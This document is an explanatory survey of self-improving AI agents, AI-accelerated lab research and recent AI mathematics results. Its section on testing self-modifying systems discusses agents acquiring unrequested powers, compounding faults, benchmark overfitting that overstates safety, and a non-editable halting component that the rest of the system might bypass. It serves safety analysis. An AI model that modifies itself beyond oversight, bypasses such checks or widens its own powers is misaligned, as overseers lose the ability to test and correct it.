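Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system consists of coding agents that rewrite the code of their own harness. The underlying model stayed fixed throughout. For the rewriting it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. The starting agent had two tools, one that ran commands and one that could only view or replace whole files. The process then repeats these steps:

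1. The system keeps an archive of all the working agents so far, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and has one child is a likelier choice than one that solves 40% and has four. Every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
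4. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and on one of the two benchmarks the best candidates attempt 200.
6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even when its score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the system discards it.

One run produced one agent in each of its 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which contains real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages.

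| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, after swapping in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after swapping in o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, for the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

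The new harness features were sensible but unremarkable. The best agents could view part of a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task, using what earlier attempts had produced, and had a model choose the best result. These features still worked with a different model, so the gains did not come from quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than its predecessor with the starting harness, but about 40 points better with the new one. Models playing the ARC-AGI-3 games likewise did far better once the harness kept their reasoning.

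Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the starting agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The archive mattered because the best SWE-bench agent descended from agents at rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

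The first control matters more for Good's argument because it suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. One would expect this when the tested task and self-improvement both consist of editing code. It would not hold for an agent that arranges meetings, because getting better at offering times would not make it better at rewriting its harness.

On the tasks it could reach, the machine did about as well as human developers had. Its best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, and its Polyglot agent far surpassed Aider, which people had developed against that benchmark for a year. The machine was still behind the best commercial agents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. The experiment shows that a frozen model can do much better with an improved harness, but the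 system need not make the improvements itself. The office agent would benefit just as much if an engineer wrote the same features.

People also controlled the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues expect that a frozen model will always limit the system that uses it, and they propose letting a future version rewrite the script that trains the model. They did not attempt this because training a large model costs so much.

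### Models that write their own lessons

SEAL changes a language model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) compares it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of facts that follow from the passage. Training on the self-edit changes the weights from θ to θ′. The updated model then takes a test on the passage without seeing it.

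An outer loop teaches the model to write self-edits that it learns well from. For each passage, the model writes five self-edits, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each one and give each copy the test. They then train the model to imitate the self-edit that raised the score most.

Zweiger and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion weights, on passages from a reading-comprehension test. They trained the model on one passage at a time and, separately, on 200 passages together.

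| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reading the passage repeatedly taught the model almost nothing, much as repetition had worked badly with the twenty invented facts. The outer loop, which trains the model to rewrite the material, accounts for 7.3 of the 14.3 points that SEAL gained on single passages, but only 2.8 of the 11.1 points it gained on 200 passages. Rewriting therefore produced much of the gain even without that training, which added less when the model had more passages to learn.

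A second experiment used Llama 3.2, a model with one billion weights, on puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. In each self-edit, the model chose settings from a menu that people had written: which rotated, flipped or resized copies of the examples to train on, how fast to learn, and for how long. It solved none of the test puzzles without training on them. With self-edits it succeeded in 20% of attempts, and after the outer loop had trained it to choose settings, in 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a set of human-chosen settings solved all of them.

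SEAL would have several drawbacks for the architects. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a single round with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. SEAL also needs questions and correct answers for every passage, and Ms Lindqvist's emails have none. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the text. But the model would then be writing the test used to judge its own edits, which is roughly the weakness Schmidhuber saw in EURISKO's search for good rules.

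Forgetting is the larger problem. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The outer loop had rewarded each edit only for what it taught, and they propose penalising edits that damage earlier knowledge. They also found that old training examples go out of date because whether a lesson is good depends on the weights of the model that studies it, so a system that changes its weights has to keep relearning how to teach itself.

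*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) follows up SEAL with a newer Qwen model of eight billion weights. It points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data, changes how the model reasons when it answers, or improves the harness around the model. But in both projects the model chose only the training data and a few settings, and a fixed procedure used these to update the weights. The paper attributes this restriction to the size of the space of possible edits, since arbitrary programs are hard to construct and harder to evaluate.

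### Improvement and the ability to improve

An agent that adds a useful line to its notes every day gets better every day, but Good's argument requires that it also get better at improving itself. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the first lines of their survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, where they write that optimising a system repeatedly does not establish that the improvement is recursive. Ren and colleagues count the note about Ms Lindqvist as self-improvement, but they require more of historical systems. They class Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its play got better while its way of learning stayed the same.

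The office agent illustrates the difference. Suppose its rule is to record any time that a client refuses. After a year, it has many accurate notes, and each helps with one client. Now suppose it changes the rule to record the reason for the refusal as well. Every note from then on is more useful, so the change improves the agent's rate of learning and not just what it knows.

A fair test would compare the agent's procedure for improving itself from early in the run with the one from late in the run. Both would get the same starting agent, computing power and number of rounds, and the test would measure how much each improves the agent. If the late procedure improves it more, the system has improved its ability to improve. A rising score alone cannot establish this, because it may come from extra computing power, from easy gains that any procedure would have found, or from adapting to the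 particular tasks in the benchmark.

By that standard, existing systems have made modest progress. Zhang and colleagues' first control comes close to such a test. It started a fixed editor and an improving one from the same agent, and the improving one made more progress. In SEAL, the outer loop made the model better at writing lessons, but most of the gain came in the first two rounds and later rounds added less and less, so r, as defined above, was below 1. Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent go further by making the editing procedure editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports gains from them in several fields.

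In a September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies do not yet establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates. Wu and colleagues identify the main constraints as the quality of feedback, the way updates interact, and the lack of independent checks. The systems can already propose many plausible edits, but it is hard to find out which ones help.

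### Laboratories whose models build the next model

The most powerful loop of this kind may be the one inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic use their models to write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into training the next model. If the next model is then better at research, the cycle resembles the one Good described, except that people are also part of it.

OpenAI published some evidence in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a record of how well the company's base models predict text, before any further training teaches them to reason or to answer questions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this as the source of their intelligence. On this view other techniques mostly harness an ability that comes from compressing a huge amount of data. The measure is log-perplexity,

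L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.91 means 40%. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is about 50%.

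Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, did an analysis for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate. METR adds that standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

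The record is not enough to tell why the loss fell. A larger model, more computing power, and better methods, whether invented by people or by AI, would all lower it. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. That would be AI improving the procedure that makes AI, but it is a forecast.

The measure has other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same although they were released nearly three years apart. During those years OpenAI's models became far more capable, almost entirely through the later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. This is evidence against Pachocki's view that the later techniques only harness what pretraining supplies, unless harnessing can make an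 enormous difference. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

A separate METR study at Anthropic examined the cause more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there, looked at internal results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI assistance alone would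 have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central finding. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, nevertheless thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's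 contribution must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

Whether the speed-up reinforces itself depends on the number r. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the cycle into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link has proved much stronger than expected. The second might fail because experiments need computer chips as well as ideas. A doubling of the pace without a chip shortage rules out the strictest versions of that worry, but a shortage could still set in later. On the third link, Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely than before,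 but far from inevitable.

Such a laboratory modifies itself as a whole, counting its staff, models and computers, but no single model in it does. When Anthropic trains a successor to a model, the old model's weights stay the same and the successor gets a new set. A workshop that uses its lathes to build better lathes also changes itself, so self-change in this sense is not enough for an intelligence explosion. It is more useful to ask how much of the cycle runs without people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the tests and the rules, and then the system ran for 80 rounds by itself. In a laboratory, people still set the goals, buy the chips and decide what to train and release. METR's estimate suggests that the work would go at little more than half its present pace without AI, but there is no corresponding estimate for the work without people.

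The models that laboratories have released so far also bear on whether intelligence requires the ability to change oneself. None of them could alter its own weights, yet they became very capable because people altered the weights for them, with more and more help from earlier models. The models needed something to keep improving them, but they did not need to do it themselves. If AI comes to do most of that work, improvement may go faster, but the resulting models could still have fixed weights.

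### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before they release it, and the results remain informative because the weights stay the same. A system that changes itself may no longer be the version they tested, so the results may not apply to it.

How far test results go out of date depends on what changes. An agent's notes are part of its input, so a test with an empty notes file is weak evidence of how the agent will behave after it has collected four thousand lines, some of them wrong. An edit to the harness can give the agent new powers, such as sending emails without asking. A change in the weights can affect abilities unrelated to the change's purpose, as happened in the experiment with invented facts. If the system can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, a tester has to consider every change the system might make later.

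Small risks also add up. Suppose that one change in a thousand introduces a serious fault that the original tests would have caught, and that the changes are independent. After 80 changes, as in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the chance of at least one such fault is about 8%. After 1,000 changes, it is 63%. Independence is a generous assumption, because changes can interact. One change might let the office agent send reminders automatically, and another might let it guess an address missing from the files. Each might pass its tests, but together they could lead the agent to send a client's drawings to a stranger.

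Developers can repeat the tests after every change, but a test used to choose which changes to keep gradually becomes less useful as a check. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so part of the apparent gain was a fit to those particular tasks. Similarly, if the system kept whichever version best answered a set of safety questions, a high score would overstate how safe it was on other questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out a quality people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make a small fault larger over the generations.

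They ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored the changes, and kept the whole archive, so that anyone can trace an agent's ancestry and read each edit. They found no harmful behaviour. These safeguards suit code better than weights, because a person can read a change to a program but not a change to millions of numbers. The researchers also suggest giving the system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. This part limits the system's freedom to improve, and it works only if the rest of the system cannot bypass it.

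In a laboratory, testing before release may also come too late, because a company can use an unreleased model to help design its successor and may never release that model. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and do not train past a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but also that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have detected almost no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

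## The record of agents in use

In 2026, models whose weights stay fixed during use solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models from the same few months could still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. The successes are stronger evidence about what intelligence requires. A single success refutes the claim that some ingredient is necessary, if the system really lacked it, whereas a failure can have many causes.

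### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates that count by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the primes below a number can never grow much faster than that number's square root, which for a trillion is a million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's model.

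According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that they also checked that the code states the hypothesis correctly, because earlier computer proofs had raised worries about altered definitions and loopholes in the software.

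Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified setting and guided the search to a comparable setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The account's one example starts from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system. The method counts points by building a function with a zero repeated many times at each one. The function can have only a limited number of zeros, so if each point accounts for many of them, there cannot be many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating one with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly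 symmetrical function into another. For a sum with X terms, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand links for a million terms.

### An earlier attempt

Anthropic had published a fuller record of an attempt on the same problem in August. According to Anthropic, its employee Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased research version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not settle the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The resulting paper names Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

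The harness was Claude Code, a coding agent that compacts its history when the context fills up. The first session produced 650 ideas, all of which failed. In the second, a lead agent coordinated about 60 sub-agents, which wrote hundreds of programs and downloaded 54 research papers.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes three and a half hours of work by one of these sub-agents, which made 53 tool calls. The lead agent, not a person, had told it to develop a particular idea. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, but used the mathematical object at its centre to reach a result by a route its instructions had not suggested.

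### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and for decades nobody had found a method with a smaller exponent. The exponent had also stayed at 3 for the related problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places. Computer scientists had come to assume that neither exponent could be lowered, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

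*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves both assumptions by giving methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The results matter for theory but make no noticeable difference in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the work on a million numbers, and it would halve the work only for a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

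An internal Claude model found the central algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had set it to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve constructions that are secure only if a certain problem is hard. Claude instead found a fast way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session ran to 16 million output tokens without human input. That is far more than a context window normally holds, so the system almost certainly summarised its history, kept notes or divided the work, though the account does not cover this.

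The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying large tables of numbers that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Only some entries of the final table are needed, so Claude's version skips the operations that serve only the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Human researchers supplied the remaining steps to 3SUM. Over many years, they had proved that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, mostly to show that problems were hard. Because of these proofs, Claude's algorithm also speeds up 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Not every related problem benefits, because some of the proofs work only in the other direction. For example, a fast way to tell whether any three of n points lie on one line would also solve 3SUM quickly, but nobody knows how to turn the new 3SUM method into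 a faster test for points on a line.

| Work | Trained model | Memory and search | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on Riemann's zeros, August | Unreleased research Claude | Claude Code, about 60 sub-agents, programs and downloaded papers | Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, and two mathematicians studied the result |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | Lean, which checks every step | Alpöge brought the starting ideas and chose the setting |
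| 3SUM and shortest paths | Internal research Claude | One session of 16 million tokens | An employee set a different task, and two experts later simplified and extended the result |

Anthropic describes another of its projects, in which Claude built a Lean proof of 13 million lines from 29,511 theorems. Each theorem was a card in a shared graph that recorded which theorems depended on which. The graph was a good external memory, similar to the office agent's notes file, except that a card received its proof only after the system had accepted it. Agents in Continual Learning Bench often clung to a wrong belief they had written down early, and an agent that works from accepted theorems is much better protected against that.

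### What the proofs refute

No robot was involved in this work, so an agent does not need its own body to do mathematics at the highest level. This fits Ma and Narayanan's view that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment, because a proof checker gives an agent external feedback it cannot argue with. Human bodies may still have been necessary, since Claude learned mathematics largely from people.

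The record also somewhat weakens the case against frozen weights. Claude moved from typical cases to all cases within one session, and the sub-agent learned from the failure of the idea it had been given. Both built on what they had found without a change to their weights. But the sessions lasted hours or days, and a person who had worked on the problem would start the next one with better intuition. Claude gets that benefit only if someone gives it the notes or trains a new model.

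Jaeger holds that algorithms cannot set or adjust their own goals. The 3SUM session seems to count against this claim, because the employee asked for better cryptographic constructions and Claude produced an attack on their foundations. Jaeger could answer that testing a construction involves trying to break it, so Claude had only found a better way of doing its job. That is a fair reply, but a mathematician who changed direction in the same way would get credit for seeing what mattered.

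Some critics question whether the results are proofs. Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary mathematical language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, not whether the system solved the problem, which is all that matters under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

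### Easy questions and steady answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four. Questions in the same group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

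Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole group of questions right four times running, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

A fall was inevitable because small error rates add up. If mistakes came at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and the other three caused few errors.

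The test makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had already got it wrong. They also kept only groups whose original question at least three out of four people had solved, yet the average person still got only 90.8% of those original questions right. The best models therefore beat the average person on one try. Nobody measured how consistent people are across 16 answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

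Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most were misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Only 58% of the questions had pictures, so the share is higher than expected from their number alone. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on arithmetic and symbols, while the models showed the opposite pattern. This fits Brooks's view that perception is harder to build than reasoning.

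When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for answering whole groups of questions correctly rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This gives some support to LeCun's view that understanding the physical world takes more than reasoning in words.

However, new versions of the same kind of model improved quickly. On the visual questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2, and OpenAI's Astra went from 73.9% in GPT-6 to 90.2% in GPT-6.2. None of these models acquired a body or began to learn on the job between versions. Further training may therefore be able to fix the weakness, although the remaining errors could be harder to fix.

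The models also had only one attempt at each answer and no tools. An agent could enlarge part of a picture, write a program to count the mugs, or check its first answer against a second. If the architects' agent has to count the doors on sixteen floor plans, its reliability will depend on whether the harness allows these steps and whether the model takes them when needed.

### Driverless cars and household robots

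Self-driving cars are among the most successful AI agents that operate in the physical world. In spring 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. The cars use cameras, laser sensors, radar and detailed maps that Waymo prepares in advance, and they can contact remote staff for advice in confusing situations. Waymo improves the cars by releasing new software to the whole fleet, so an individual car does not learn new habits on the road.

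This weakens the claim that a machine must learn continually from its own experience to cope with the physical world. It fits better with the claim that innate structure helps, because before the trip began, engineers had supplied the maps, chosen the sensors and limited where the car could go. Jaeger would add that people also supplied the purpose, since the passenger decides where to go.

Household robots were much less advanced at that time. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it planned for remote operators to guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that drivers mostly follow, but in a kitchen the cup may be behind the toaster, the cupboard may stick, and the owner may want the good glasses washed by hand. Finding the cup is a perception problem, and partly hidden objects also caused a recurring share of the errors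 in Humanity's First Exam. How the owner wants the glasses washed is local knowledge, which a robot has to acquire in the house, as the office agent had to learn Ms Lindqvist's preferences.

The record does not show that robots need a different design. They have had far less data to learn from than language models, because nobody has collected billions of examples of physical experience, such as how it feels to open a stiff cupboard.

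### Work with and without an answer key

In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

Being able to check an answer helps both in training and in use. During training, a model can attempt a huge number of problems and receive a correct reward for each. In use, an agent can try 650 ideas, discard them all and start again. The architects' agent cannot test hundreds of kitchen proposals on Ms Lindqvist in this way. It can check that an appointment is in the calendar, but whether this was the right week to press her for a decision may never become clear. Williams suggests that future models could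 solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The visual errors do not fit this division neatly. Many models miscounted the mugs without steam, even though the count has a definite answer that anyone can check. Open-endedness is therefore one of several sources of error.

The gap has at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions. If Jaeger is right that programs cannot cope with undefined problems, the gap should persist no matter how good models become at mathematics. If the cause is a lack of reliable rewards, as Silver and Sutton's argument implies, the gap should shrink once someone finds a good way for models to learn from slow and ambiguous consequences. If companies have simply put more effort into mathematics and code, where success is easy to measure, the gap should shrink in any other area they work on. The gap in 2026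 is consistent with all three.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

In the 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one of the clearest arguments that agents would stall. Patel named the lack of continual learning as a main obstacle, arguing that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil reads the notes and tries to play well straight away. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any office work.

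On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann announcement, Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

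Patel's change of mind is weaker evidence against the need for continual learning than it may seem. Written notes work well in mathematics because an agent can write a lemma down in full. Success there is little evidence that notes are enough for learning to play the saxophone. And if AI does match the best AI researchers, it may work out how to make systems learn continually. Patel's new dates would then prove right without showing that continual learning had been unnecessary.

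In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone, like Patel, had underestimated progress. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, missed by the most. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected more than most, but he predicted that by the end of 2026 models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they reached 94% by September.

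The announced solution to the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even more. Mowshowitz notes that in July forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and that shortly before the announcement they still expected one in 2035. When asked for the probability of a solution within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05%.

These misses count against anyone who expected the current design to stall in mathematics by 2026. They are weaker evidence against critics of agents in general, because most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results and company revenue, and such forecasts do not depend on any particular view of what agents lack. A forecast can also underestimate progress in mathematics and still be roughly right about household chores.

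### Changing several things at once

Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis fell short and its November attempt succeeded, but too much changed between them to tell what made the difference. Sumner guided the first attempt, while Alpöge, a number theorist, guided the second. Alpöge's timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which the August agents could not have used. Alpöge and Claude had also been working together for months, and the August run left results that later work could build on.

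Finding out which of these mattered would require changing them one at a time. Claude would have to attempt the problem without Alpöge, and Alpöge would have to attempt it with the August model. The agents would have to work once with their notes and once with the notes wiped after every session, as the agents in Continual Learning Bench did. The Foundation came closer to this with the ARC-AGI-3 games when it ran the same model in two harnesses and found that the score depended heavily on the harness. Nobody has done this for a great theorem, and nobody can do it cleanly once the problem is solved, because later models may train on the answer.

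Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic reported the August failure because it led to something new, but attempts that produce nothing usually go unreported. Without the number of failures, a list of solved problems shows what agents can do but not how often they succeed.

The 3SUM session separates the agent's work from human help better than the others do, because nobody intervened while it ran. But an employee had chosen the field, and the model had learned from the work of the people who built the links between the problems. Measuring how much the agent relied on that work would require training a similar model without it, which would be expensive and would probably produce a model that is worse at mathematics.
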